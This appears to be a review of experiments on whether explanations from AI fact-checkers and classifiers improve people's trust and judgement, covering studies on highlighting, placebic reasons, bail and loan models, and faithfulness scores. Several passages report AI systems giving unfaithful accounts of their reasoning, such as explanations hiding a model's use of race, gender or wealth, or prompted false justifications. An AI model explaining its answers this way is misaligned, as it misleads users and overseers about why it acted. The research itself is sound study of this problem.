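
In the 2026 experiment by Irons and colleagues, which used articles about wildlife, explanations by GPT-OSS:20B made people much more likely to accept wrong answers. The table shows the experiment's estimated acceptance rates alongside Warren and colleagues' results.

| Study | What people saw | Accepted when correct | Accepted when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
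| Warren and colleagues | Verdict and evidence | 73% | 36% | 37 points |
| Warren and colleagues | Verdict, evidence and verdict explanation | 76% | 39% | 37 points |
| Irons and colleagues | Full article | 91% | 26% | 65 points |
| Irons and colleagues | Three paragraphs | 84% | 19% | 65 points |
| Irons and colleagues | Explanation only | 98% | 60% | 39 points |

The most obvious difference between the studies is whether people given an explanation could also see the evidence. In Warren and colleagues' study, they could. Irons and colleagues let only one group open the article, and the explanation group could check the explanation only against their own knowledge. The two results are therefore compatible, and it seems plausible that explanations do more harm when readers can't see the evidence.

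Irons and colleagues' explanations gave people both a verdict on whether the answer was right and the reasons for it. People who read the article or the paragraphs saw the answer but no verdict on it. Danry and colleagues' experiment with headlines showed how much a verdict can influence people even without reasons. In Warren and colleagues' study, every group saw the verdict, so comparing the groups doesn't measure its influence.

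Irons and colleagues offer a similar account, drawing on automation research which finds that automating the search for information tends to help people, while automating the decision makes them worse at catching errors. Retrieving paragraphs automates the search, and an explanation that endorses an answer also automates part of the decision.

Several other differences between the studies could have contributed. Participants in Irons and colleagues' study believed the explanations were independent checks by another AI. About 30% of the answers they saw were wrong, compared with half of the verdicts in Warren and colleagues' study, so they had fewer chances to become suspicious. They also had to call each answer correct or incorrect, without the option of doing more research.

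Inattention is a less likely cause, because Irons and colleagues excluded a participant's responses to an article if the participant had opened fewer than four of its five explanations. Nearly all the remaining judgements therefore came from people who had at least opened the explanation.

The findings on trust fit the same account. Irons and colleagues' explanations raised trust in the AI that had produced the answers, while Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between their groups. In both studies, people who trusted the AI more also accepted more of its output. In Irons and colleagues' study, acceptance correlated with trust in the AI (0.57) but hardly at all with trust in the explanations, paragraphs or articles (0.06). Asking people whether they trust a fact-checker's explanations may therefore reveal little about how the explanations affect them.

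### Checking an automatic verdict against the data

These experiments gave people evidence that somebody else had selected. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, Nguyen-Truong, Du and colleagues (2026) watched 22 people check an article about the film industry. The participants had access to the article's underlying data on 1,724 films. A browser extension gave them four tools: an automatic check that returned a verdict with its reasoning and a chart, an AI chat, a searchable table, and a chart builder.

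Participants rarely stopped at the automatic verdict. Nine tended to begin with the AI and then confirm its answer by hand, six began by hand and used the AI as a supplement, and four did both in parallel. They used the automatic check on 90 of the 156 claims they investigated and the chart builder on 105. They opened the chart builder 55 times to test the conclusion of a finished automatic check. One participant relied on the AI until the automatic check got a verdict wrong, then relied mainly on charts.

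Ten people stopped checking once their own chart clearly supported or contradicted the claim, and ten wanted several tools to agree. Nguyen-Truong and colleagues describe trust in the AI as growing when the tools agreed and falling when the AI's outputs were inconsistent. But agreement can be weak evidence, because the automatic check and the chat both use a language model on the same data and may make the same mistake. A chart the reader builds is a more independent test if they choose the right variables and interpret it correctly.

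These participants probably checked more than most readers would. All of them had university degrees, and they rated their experience with data visualisation at 5.7 out of 7 on average. The researchers also told them that the study was about how they verify claims. One participant found building charts "too much of a mental task" and relied on the AI tools instead. Many ordinary readers might do the same.

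Some people didn't catch the problems even though they had access to the data. The researchers had planted two misleading claims in the article, yet 7 of the 22 participants didn't call any claim misleading. Some of the seven may never have checked those two claims, or may have judged them unverifiable. But confidence was high throughout, averaging 6.35 out of 7, and two of the seven gave the maximum confidence rating to every verdict they submitted.

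## Highlighted words that do or do not reflect the model

Faithfulness is easier to control and check when an explanation consists of highlighted words instead of sentences. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI* (Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert, 2019) reports an early experiment that deliberately varied faithfulness. It used classifiers, which are programs that sort items into categories, to label tweets "offensive" or "not offensive". Some highlights marked the words behind a classifier's output, and others marked randomly chosen words. The task wasn't fact-checking, but the label plays the same role as a verdict. The classifiers were small and far simpler than today's language models.

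### Nine versions of one tool

Participants played a company's social media manager looking for offensive tweets. They labelled 15 tweets alone, then 15 described as "very similar" with a tool's help. The second set was the same 15 tweets, so the researchers could see which answers changed. Of the 327 participants, 286 gave usable data, about 32 for each of nine versions of the tool.

The nine versions combined three classifiers with three kinds of highlighting. The best classifier, a neural network, classified 97% of tweets correctly. The same network trained on reversed labels got only 3% right. The third classifier, which got 76% right, counted each word equally for or against "offensive" and went with the majority.

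In the faithful versions, the tool coloured four words in each tweet. The tweets averaged 14 or 15 words. Papenmeier's master's thesis, *Trust in automated decision making* (2019), explains how the researchers chose the coloured words. For the two neural networks, a program called L2X looked for the words that carried the most information about the network's output. For the voting classifier, the researchers picked four words at random from those that voted for the winning label. The random versions coloured four random words from anywhere in the tweet, and the remaining versions coloured none.

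### Rerunning the classifier on the highlighted words

Papenmeier and colleagues checked how faithful the explanations were, which they call fidelity, by deleting everything except the highlighted words and running the classifier again. If those words were the real reasons for the label, the classifier should give the same label as before. The table shows how often it did with four highlighted words and with one.

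| Classifier's accuracy | Four faithful words | Four random words | One faithful word | One random word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 98% | 74% | 97% | 58% |
| 76% | 100% | 77% | 100% | 64% |
| 3% | 97% | 72% | 97% | 59% |

The figures for four random words are high because there were only two labels, so guessing would match about half the time, and because four words are more than a quarter of an average tweet, so they often included one that mattered. The experiment therefore compared very faithful highlights with partly faithful ones.

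The contrast in fidelity also varied across the study's ten sets of 15 tweets. In one set, random words reproduced the best classifier's label for 93% of the tweets, while in two others they did so for only 53%. Some people in the "low-fidelity" group therefore saw highlights nearly as faithful as everyone else's.

The test shows that the highlighted words were enough to produce the label, but not that the classifier needed them, since other words in the tweet might have been enough too. For the voting classifier, a score of 100% was practically guaranteed, because four votes for "offensive" and none against will always produce "offensive". The highlights faithfully show which side won, but they leave out every word that voted the other way, so a reader can't tell a vote of five to four from a vote of nine to nil.

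Even so, this is a real check on the explanations that participants saw, which most of the experiments with language models lack.

### Accuracy mattered more than highlighting

Participants filled in a 19-item trust questionnaire on a five-point scale. The averages were as follows.

| Classifier's accuracy | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
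| 76% | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Accuracy affected trust the most. Participants trusted every version of a more accurate classifier more than every version of a less accurate one. This may not carry over to fact-checking, because participants could see the classifier's mistakes. Most people can tell whether a tweet is offensive just by reading it. Readers of a fact-check usually can't spot errors that way, so they may depend more on the explanation.

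Highlights never raised trust. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered it by 0.4 points, while faithful ones made no significant difference. Random highlights also lowered people's ratings of how well they understood the system from 3.7 to 2.9, which is the study's best evidence that faithfulness matters.

With the best classifier, however, both kinds of highlighting lowered trust by about 0.3 points. Papenmeier and colleagues suggest that people expect a system to reason as they do, and that even faithful highlights can disappoint them because those highlights reflect statistical patterns.

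Highlighting made no significant difference to trust in the worst classifier. The researchers conclude that faithful explanations can't trick people into trusting a bad system. That seems too general, because participants had just watched this classifier get at least 14 of 15 tweets wrong. A faithful explanation ought to lower trust in a bad classifier by helping to expose the problem, but trust in this one was already so low that it had little room to fall.

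### What people did with the labels

The researchers also counted how often people changed their own answer to match the classifier's. The table gives these changes as a share of the opportunities to switch. The last column, calculated from the published rates, shows how selective people were.

| Classifier's accuracy | Highlights | Switched to a correct label | Switched to a wrong label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
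| 97% | Faithful | 32% | 36% | −4 points |
| 97% | Random | 19% | 17% | 2 points |
| 97% | None | 26% | 6% | 20 points |
| 76% | Faithful | 27% | 12% | 15 points |
| 76% | Random | 19% | 13% | 6 points |
| 76% | None | 33% | 11% | 22 points |
| 3% | Faithful | 17% | 7% | 10 points |
| 3% | Random | 25% | 7% | 18 points |
| 3% | None | 33% | 9% | 24 points |

People who used the best classifier without highlights reported the most trust, yet it rarely led them to switch to a wrong label. Those who saw faithful highlights reported less trust but switched to a wrong label six times as often. Papenmeier and colleagues take this as a sign that the trust people report doesn't match their behaviour.

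But the best classifier made at most one mistake in each set of 15 tweets, so each person had at most one chance to follow a wrong prediction. With about 32 people per group, 36% is at most a dozen people, and 6% is about two. If these rates measured trust, people would also have trusted the best classifier without highlights (6%) slightly less than the worst one (9%), which is hard to believe. The researchers call the results of this measure ambiguous.

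For all three classifiers, people switched most selectively when they saw no highlights. The results for the 76% classifier are the most informative, because it gave people several correct and several wrong labels. With that classifier, people switched more selectively when they saw faithful highlights than random ones, but less selectively than when they saw none. The paper doesn't test whether these differences are statistically significant, so they could be due to chance, but they give no sign that faithful highlights helped people tell correct labels from wrong ones.

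Random highlights seem to have made people generally warier. When someone's first answer matched a wrong label from the 76% classifier, they corrected it in 19% of cases with random highlights, compared with 9% with faithful highlights and 5% with none. But people shown random highlights also switched to the classifier's correct labels less often.

### Random words look random

The experiment's main weakness is that random highlights also look senseless. They will often fall on words like "the" or "and", which are implausible reasons for calling a tweet offensive. The random highlights were therefore both less faithful and less plausible, and either difference could have lowered trust. Plausibility is the more likely cause, because people could see the highlighted words but not which words the classifier had used.

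The results for the worst classifier point the same way, but they are weak evidence because trust was so low in every version. This classifier had learned the labels in reverse, so its faithful highlights presumably included swear words as reasons for "not offensive". Participants trusted it no more with those highlights than with random ones.

A clean test would need unfaithful highlights that look as convincing as faithful ones. For example, if a tweet contained two insults and the classifier reacted to only one, researchers could highlight the other. They could also tell people how faithful the highlights are, perhaps with a score. Papenmeier and colleagues leave it to future research to find out whether people would accept explanations that look meaningful but aren't faithful.

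### Reasons that contain no information

An earlier experiment gave some reason to expect that random highlights would work as well as faithful ones. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes how someone asked to go ahead of people at a library's copying machine. Some people heard no reason, some heard that the person was in a rush, and others heard only that the person had "to make copies", which explains nothing. When the person had five pages to copy, 60% agreed without a reason, 94% with the real reason and 93% with the empty one.

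Langer and colleagues thought that people often comply automatically when they hear something that sounds like a reason. The effect faded when the request grew to 20 pages. People then paid more attention and were more likely to agree if the reason was real.

The finding is well known but less well tested. A blog post, *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), counts 1,514 citations and complains that many are unskeptical. Folkes (1985), in *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, repeated parts of the experiment and found in a first study of 82 people that compliance depended on the kind of reason given. People may therefore have been paying more attention than the original result suggests.

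If empty reasons work mainly when little is at stake, they should affect a curious reader skimming fact-checks more than a journalist about to publish. Paid participants in online experiments also have little to lose from a wrong answer, so explanations may sway the journalist less than these experiments suggest.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested the idea on software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Thirty people, in three groups of ten, used a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group got no explanations, another got explanations of how the app calculated calories and nutrients, and the third got empty explanations, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

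Nine of the ten people with empty explanations agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, as did all ten with real explanations and two with none. Eight people with empty explanations felt they understood how the algorithm had processed the data, compared with six with real ones. The groups were too small to show that the two kinds of explanation work equally well, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests.

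The app also recommended a salad for lunch, although the mother disliked salad. Nobody in the group without explanations chose it, but four people in each of the other groups did. A difference of four people in ten could easily be chance.

The empty explanations also had some content. One told people that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. The group without explanations got no such promise, and some participants mentioned it when they explained their choice of meal. The promise could have persuaded people to choose the salad even if they didn't respond automatically to the word "because".

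Eiband and colleagues' study varied how much information the explanations contained, not whether they were faithful. The app was a mock-up with no algorithm behind it, so even the "real" explanations described a calculation that never took place. The study is still sometimes treated as a test of faithfulness. *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 21 studies from 2015 to 2019, 17 of which included explanations. It found only two that manipulated fidelity, and it discusses Eiband and colleagues' result as a worrying example.

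### Keyword heatmaps for fake news

Mohseni, Yang and colleagues (2020) used highlighting in a task much closer to fact-checking. For *Machine Learning Explanations to Prevent Overtrust in Fake News Detection*, they built a detector that averaged the outputs of four small models trained on headlines from Snopes and related articles. It was right about 74% of the time. Participants went through a queue of news stories, half of them false, and chose 12 true ones to share. They could also report stories as fake or skip them. The researchers arranged the queue so that three out of every four detector verdicts were correct.

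Some people saw only the verdict and the detector's confidence. Others also saw one of three kinds of explanation:

- a heatmap that shaded words in the headline and articles according to the models' attention weights, the kind of internal measurement that CLUE uses
- charts of how much each article and source had contributed, along with the three most important sentences
- all of these together

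Mohseni and colleagues don't report testing whether the highlighted words determined the verdict. They also removed very small scores to make the heatmaps easier to read, which they describe as a trade-off between clarity and faithfulness. The detector averaged four models, but the heatmaps came from only some of them, so they could be perfectly faithful to those models and still misrepresent how the detector reached its verdict.

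People who saw only the heatmaps agreed with 51% of the detector's verdicts, compared with about 70% in each of the other groups that saw verdicts. They also estimated its accuracy at 46% on average, while people who saw no explanations estimated 53%. Mohseni and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps helped people avoid trusting the detector too much by showing them that it relied on keywords.

This conclusion is questionable. All the groups used the same detector, and it was right 75% of the time. The group with heatmaps underestimated its accuracy the most. If 75% of the verdicts they judged were correct, they must also have rejected many correct ones. They rejected 49% of the verdicts, and at most 25% were wrong, so at least 24% were verdicts that they rejected although they were correct. That is about a third of all the correct verdicts. (The true share could differ somewhat, because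 people could skip stories.)

The published agreement rates don't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, so they can't show whether the heatmaps made people more selective. The results are only partly consistent with calibrated reliance. People may have rejected nearly all the wrong verdicts along with a third of the correct ones, or accepted and rejected verdicts roughly at random.

The heatmaps didn't help people predict the detector's verdicts either. Near the end of the study, participants had to guess some verdicts before seeing them. Those with heatmaps guessed right 55% of the time, slightly less often than people without explanations, though the difference was not significant. Knowing that the detector used keywords was apparently not enough to predict its verdicts. When asked how it worked, 64% of the heatmap group mentioned the importance of keywords, compared with 18% of people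 without explanations.

When people saw all the explanations together, 75% of the stories they shared were true, compared with 68% for people who had no detector. But the explanations didn't significantly improve on the verdicts alone. The researchers didn't report this measure for the group that saw only heatmaps, where it would have been most useful.

### Displays with no model behind them

In *XAI in Automated Fact-Checking?* (2023), Lim and Perrault compared five ways of explaining a fact-checker's verdicts (XAI stands for explainable artificial intelligence). They divided 180 people into six groups of 30 and showed everyone 12 political headlines labelled true or false. One group got no explanation. Three groups saw how much each word in the headline had supposedly contributed to the verdict, displayed in the style of LIME, SHAP or attention, which are common ways of estimating or displaying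 the influence of words. Of the other two groups, one saw social media comments and the other saw excerpts from news articles.

The researchers drew the displays by hand without using a model, so there was no model output to check them against. But they gave the three word displays the same underlying numbers. If the LIME version showed a 26% probability that a headline was fake, the SHAP version showed 26% of its bar in red.

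Participants rated each headline from 1 (false) to 4 (true), and Lim and Perrault converted the ratings into agreement scores. The group that saw only labels averaged 3.24 out of 4. The SHAP group averaged 3.49, which was significantly higher, while the attention group averaged 3.21, even though both displays used the same invented numbers. Lim and Perrault suggest that SHAP was more convincing because it showed whether each word counted for or against the headline, whereas the attention display used only one colour.

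When a study compares faithful and unfaithful highlights, a difference in their appearance could by itself produce a difference in trust. Papenmeier and colleagues avoided this problem by colouring the same number of words in the same way in both versions.

The experiment can't show whether explanations made people more selective. Lim and Perrault scored agreement against the truth of the headline, which measures agreement with the fact-checker only if all its verdicts were correct. In that case, people had no wrong verdicts to reject.

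Ratings varied less from person to person in the LIME and SHAP groups than in the group without explanations. The researchers read this as evidence that people relied on the explanations and could judge the news more confidently. It suggests that the explanations influenced people, but a persuasive explanation for a wrong verdict might lead them to the same wrong judgment.

One participant complained that the attention version "did not highlight some important keywords in the news". The participant had no way of knowing which words the fact-checker relied on, and in fact no fact-checker had relied on any. They were judging plausibility by comparing the highlights with the words they themselves thought mattered.

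Other participants worried that people could learn which words the fact-checker relied on and write false posts to get past it. Lim and Perrault therefore suggest showing word-level explanations only to developers and professional fact-checkers. The risk comes mainly from faithful highlights, since avoiding words that the model never used wouldn't help a false post get past it. The operator of a public fact-checker might therefore have a reason to withhold its most faithful explanations, even if they would help readers.

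## Explanations that misstate what a model uses

The unfaithful explanations in Papenmeier and colleagues' experiment were random highlights, which looked senseless. Unfaithful explanations that look sensible are more worrying. Two experiments outside fact-checking, neither of which used a language model, addressed faithfulness most directly. In one, law students decided whether to trust a bail model after reading explanations that hid its use of race. In the other, doctors and computer science students saw highlighted images, each with a score for how faithful the highlighting was.

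### A bail model that used race and gender

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) used records of about 32,000 defendants released on bail by US state courts. They built a model that labels defendants "risky" or "not risky", because judges deciding on bail must predict whether a defendant will flee or commit another crime.

They first surveyed 47 law students, all at least somewhat familiar with bail decisions. The students marked which of the 37 features in the records, such as age, rent and past arrests, a model should use and which it should leave out. Race and gender were clearly the most common choices to leave out. The features that most students wanted the model to use were earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

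The researchers then built a model that went against both preferences by using race and gender and ignoring the jail and court records. It consisted of if-then rules, one of which labelled African American men risky if they paid no rent. It was right for 83% of defendants in a test set.

They also used a program to generate three explanations of this model. Each was another set of if-then rules that imitated the model's outputs, but the researchers controlled which features it could mention. Forty-one of the students then saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

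| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail and court record | Same output as the model | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The third explanation made students almost ten times as likely to trust a model they would otherwise have rejected. The percentages imply groups of only about ten people, with roughly 1 of 11 trusting the model after seeing the real rules and 8 of 9 after seeing the third explanation. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance, even in such small groups, but the difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people.

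### Matching the outputs without giving the reasons

Lakkaraju and Bastani use "fidelity" for the share of cases in which an explanation's rules give the same output as the model. Fidelity is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, because two sets of rules can give the same output in nearly every case for different reasons.

In the example their proof uses, every case has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, which are always equal. The model answers "yes" if x₂ is at least zero, but according to the explanation, it answers "yes" if x₁ is at least zero. The explanation has perfect fidelity, yet it names a number the model never uses.

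Real features are rarely so closely tied, but an approximate version also works. Imagine a substitute model that isn't allowed to use race or gender and imitates the original through correlated features. Let r be the share of cases in which the two models disagree, and d the share in which the best unrestricted explanation disagrees with the original. Let a be the extra disagreement from keeping race and gender out of an explanation of the substitute. Lakkaraju and Bastani show that some explanation without race and gender then disagrees with the original model in at most

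d + 2r + a

of cases. If d and r are both 1% and a is zero, that explanation has a fidelity of at least 97%.

Changing only the recorded race of some defendants could reveal that the explanation misstates what the model uses. Testing the explanation on more defendants from the same courts wouldn't, because race would still be correlated with the features that stand in for it.

### What the students reacted to

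The second explanation helps to separate the effect of faithfulness from the effect of content. It was partly unfaithful, since it mentioned jail and court records that the model ignored, but students who read it distrusted the model as much as those who saw the real rules. Students' written reasons also mostly concerned whether race and gender appeared. A more faithful explanation protected students from misplaced trust only because it contained something they objected to.

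As with the random highlights, people seem to have judged the explanations by what they could see. This time the first and third explanations looked better than the real rules, so trust rose.

The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations were correlational, not causal. Most students who read the first or third explanation trusted the model anyway, so a similar disclaimer under a fact-checker's explanation might not reduce trust much. The warning may still have had some effect, since there was no group without it for comparison.

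The experiment measured trust in a model as a whole and did not ask participants to accept or reject its output for a particular defendant. The earlier survey may also have made the students unusually alert to race and gender. The six law students left over from the main experiment could explore several explanations of the model, including how it treated defendants of different races, and only one trusted it. The group was tiny, but the result suggests that people could find the problem when they were able to ask about it.

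### The same substitution in a fact-checker

Suppose a fact-checker has learned to answer "false" to every claim by a politician called Ada Marsh and "true" to every claim by her colleague Tom Osei. Its explanations compare each claim with official statistics and never mention the speaker. Of 100 claims by each politician, 97 of Marsh's conflict with the statistics and 97 of Osei's agree with them. The statistics therefore match the verdict for 194 of the 200 claims, a fidelity of 97%.

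For those 194 claims, the verdict is correct and the explanation can be sound. A reader who looks up the figures will find that they support the verdict. In the other six, Marsh quotes the figure correctly but the fact-checker still answers "false", so its explanation has to misread the figure or dispute another one. If Marsh hires a more careful speechwriter, most of the verdicts on her claims could become wrong. Attributing one of her claims to Osei would reveal the problem, because the verdict would change even though the statistics hadn't.

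Language models can also give other reasons in place of the ones that influenced their answers, without anyone designing them to. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and kept everything else the same, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations referred to age, skills and personality but never to gender.

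Matton and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. They had GPT-4o change or remove one piece of information in a question, measured how much the tested model's answers changed, and compared this with how often its explanations mentioned that information. One question asked which of two men helping at a bake sale was incompetent, the rich one or the low-income one. GPT-4o's explanations never mentioned the men's wealth, which had a large effect on its answers (0.64 on the researchers' measure), but always mentioned what the men were doing, which had almost no effect (0.03).

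An explanation that names the right feature may not be enough either. In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Baumler and colleagues, 2023), 350 people judged loan applications with help from a simple statistical model that was biased against women. The model used gender directly in some groups and the applicant's university in others, and several of those universities were women's colleges. The explanations correctly showed how much each visible feature contributed.

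These explanations helped people notice the unfairness when the model used gender, but not when it used the university. With either model, people who saw explanations approved fewer women than people who didn't. When the model used the university, also telling people about the model's bias and the link between university and gender made them more aware of the unfairness and made their decisions fairer.

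A faithful explanation can fail to inform readers who don't know what a feature stands for. For example, an explanation might correctly show that a verdict depended on a claim's wording, but readers may not realize that this wording mostly indicates the speaker's political party.

### Telling people how faithful an explanation is

If readers can't see whether an explanation is faithful, a fact-checker could display that information. Han, Ektefaie and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, tested how 22 doctors and 22 computer science students would use it. The participants imagined that a company or regulator had hired them to recommend or reject image classifiers. They first classified each image themselves, then saw which parts of it had supposedly mattered to the classifier, along with an "F-score" between 0 and 1 for the explanation's faithfulness.

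An F-score is the share of altered versions of an image for which a simple model built from the explanation gives the same output as the classifier, or a similar one. If the alterations change one feature without changing those correlated with it, the score could expose a substitution like the one in the bail model.

The classifiers in this experiment were hypothetical, however, so the researchers chose the scores instead of calculating them. They drew the highlighting in Adobe Illustrator and gave it either an extremely low score, such as 0.05, or an extremely high one, such as 0.95. They told participants that every classifier was 97% accurate.

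Half of the highlighting agreed with expert knowledge, for example by marking the diseased part of a lung, and half did not. In one task, participants distinguished pneumonia from a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, so the doctors were the experts. In another, they distinguished male from female monarch butterflies, which the researchers had taught only the students to do, so the doctors were the laypeople.

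Participants rated each classifier from −2 (reject) to 2 (recommend). The table shows how much higher the average rating was when the highlighting agreed with expert knowledge, and when it had a high score.

| Group | Agreement, high score | Agreement, low score | High score, highlighting agreed | High score, highlighting disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, X-rays (experts) | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
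| Students, butterflies (experts) | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Students, X-rays (laypeople) | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Doctors, butterflies (laypeople) | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

Experts clearly relied on whether the explanations agreed with what they knew. In a third task, distinguishing monarch from viceroy butterflies, both groups were taught and behaved like experts. One doctor wrote that the heat maps mattered more "than any F value stats".

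Han and colleagues conclude that laypeople, by contrast, base their trust on faithfulness, but the evidence for this is much weaker. Of the four effects of a high score on laypeople, only the 0.80 effect is statistically significant, and it comes from doctors looking at butterflies. Students looking at X-rays hardly responded to the score. When the highlighting agreed with medical knowledge, the doctors responded to the score more than the students did, though neither effect was significant after correction for multiple tests.

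### Whether the experts were wrong to ignore the score

Han and colleagues are too hard on experts when they write that laypeople "correctly focus" on faithfulness while experts fail to check it first. If a faithful explanation shows that a classifier uses the wrong part of a lung, a doctor has a good reason to reject the classifier. The 1.81-point difference in the doctors' ratings is therefore mostly sensible. The 1.11-point difference when the score was low is a mistake, because highlighting that doesn't reflect the classifier gives no reason to recommend or reject the classifier.

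In all four groups of experts, including both groups in the third task, agreement mattered less when the score was low. The reduction ranged from about 10% to 40%. Han and colleagues don't test this reduction for significance, but it suggests that experts didn't ignore the score completely.

A faithful explanation gave laypeople little reason to recommend a classifier. It can show that a classifier works badly, but only to someone who can judge what it shows. One student used the score for the X-rays because "I didn't know whether what it highlighted was correct", and may have been treating the score as a measure of the classifier's quality.

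The experiment shows how people respond when they are told an explanation is unfaithful, not whether they can detect this themselves. Trust also fell when Sharma and colleagues had language models lie about their reasoning, but in that study the text itself was different. Readers of real fact-checks usually get no score, and a real score would seldom be as clear-cut as 0.05 or 0.95.

The statistics should also be read with caution, because the filter applied to responses may not have worked as described. The researchers said they kept experts' responses only if the experts had classified all four images in a task correctly, and laypeople's only if they had got all four wrong. Someone guessing between two answers would get all four wrong only one time in 16, yet the published test results imply that the analysis included about 20 laypeople per task.

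To allow for their 36 tests, the researchers divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 36. They print the result as 0.0001, but it is about 0.0014. The results they mark as significant are consistent with the correct threshold. Under the printed threshold, the only significant effect for laypeople (p = 0.00077) would no longer be significant, nor would three of the eight effects of agreement on experts.

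The results for doctors and X-rays probably contain another mistake. The paper lists test statistics of 5.78 and 4.50 for the two effects of agreement, and the same two numbers for one group in the third task, although the average effects differ. The doctors' effects are large enough that a correction probably wouldn't change the conclusion.

### What professional fact-checkers want to know

Like the doctors, professional fact-checkers may trust a tool because its explanations resemble their own reasoning, whether or not the tool works that way. *Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) offers some support for this, based on interviews in mid-2024 with ten fact-checkers from five continents. One Indian fact-checker described being half sure that something was AI-generated and becoming more confident when a detection tool also classified it that way. Others doubted a tool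 when its confidence score conflicted with their own impression.

Expert trivia players also misjudge when to trust an AI. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, had teams give their own answers before seeing those of two AI teammates, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When one AI teammate agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other gave the correct one, the team failed to adopt the correct answer 64.5% of the time. Players also tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, although other features better predicted whether the AI was right.

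Fact-checkers look things up, whereas the doctors could only compare the highlighting with what they already knew. Fact-checkers are also experts in checking, not in every subject they check, and some of those interviewed described asking officials or academics for help.

Users of automated fact-checkers may often be somewhere between expert and layperson. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped people by how well they knew each problem. People who knew how to solve it did very well with a summary of the model's reasoning. For people who had some familiarity with the problem but weren't confident, the summary helped least, and arguments for and against the answer helped most.

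The fact-checkers most wanted to be able to repeat and verify a tool's work. They asked for the sources it checked, the search terms it used, the passages that led to the verdict, and any gaps in the evidence. An American journalist and trainer would still click through to every source to make sure it "says what the AI says it says".

Software can log a model's searches and sources as they happen, so an explanation could report them faithfully without relying on the model to describe them afterwards. It is harder to record which passage the model based its verdict on. A fact-checker who repeated every step in the explanation of a verdict on Ada Marsh might confirm both the statistics and the verdict without learning that the model had based the verdict on her name. This wouldn't harm the article they were writing, but it would matter if they then checked the tool's later verdicts less carefully.

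The fact-checkers disagreed about how much faithfulness matters. Three wanted explanations they could understand and pass on to readers, even if these didn't represent the tool's inner workings. The American trainer worried that a tool might be "hallucinating the methodology". Fact-checkers' own articles aren't full records of their work either. One said research "can be chaotic" and the article has to turn it into a logical story. Readers can still retrace the evidence, which is perhaps why some fact-checkers were willing to accept the same kind of account from a machine.

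A faithfulness score alone would probably not satisfy the participants. Several found confidence percentages unhelpful, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Another said a percentage without reasons would make him more sceptical, but he would welcome an explanation of why the tool was unsure, for example, that a source's author had often had papers retracted.

Matton and colleagues give a further reason not to rely on a single faithfulness score. On their questions about social stereotypes, GPT-3.5 scored highest, at 0.75, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o, although the uncertainty ranges overlapped widely. Yet GPT-3.5's explanations hid social bias more often than GPT-4o's did, while GPT-4o's more often hid the apparent influence of safety training. The researchers recommend telling users what a model's explanations tend to leave out. For the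 invented fact-checker, a note that its verdicts depend on who is speaking would be more useful than a score.

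## Whether readers notice false or broken reasoning

The law students who read misleading explanations of the bail model had little chance of noticing the substitution, because the rules they saw looked sensible. Readers might do better when the text itself contains something wrong. Researchers have tested this by telling a model to lie about its reasons, and by breaking reasoning to see who notices.

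### False justifications, one at a time and side by side

In 2024, Sharma and colleagues asked 99 people to imagine they were journalists choosing a headline with help from assistants. Participants read a snippet of an article and rated 11 suggested headlines, one after another. The article's original journalist wrote one, and GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the rest, most of them with a justification. For two of the 11, the researchers prompted the model to make up an explanation that differed from the logic it had actually followed.

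People rated their agreement with "I trust this assistant" from 1 to 5, and the average was close to 4. The type of response did not significantly affect trust (p = 0.60) or whether people thought the response made sense or was useful.

When people ranked the responses side by side, they clearly trusted false justifications less than ordinary ones, but more than a headline with no justification. The second difference may be overstated, because the researchers introduced the headline with no justification by claiming that the assistant had chosen it "after thinking deeply and considering a wide range of possibilities". Some participants commented that this kind of claim made a response less trustworthy.

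Rating explanations separately is closer to ordinary use, since a fact-checker normally shows one explanation for each claim. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people are poor at catching deception in an isolated response. But the ratings didn't distinguish the journalist's headline from the model's either, so the trust question may have been too insensitive to detect much. The researchers also tested all 11 types together, which could hide a small difference between false and ordinary justifications.

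The rankings don't show that people detected unfaithfulness. Sharma and colleagues assumed that the ordinary justifications were faithful. They also told the model to depart from its "actual logic", but a model has no record of that logic. In one version, the false justification also referred to randomly chosen headlines that readers could see were irrelevant to the article.

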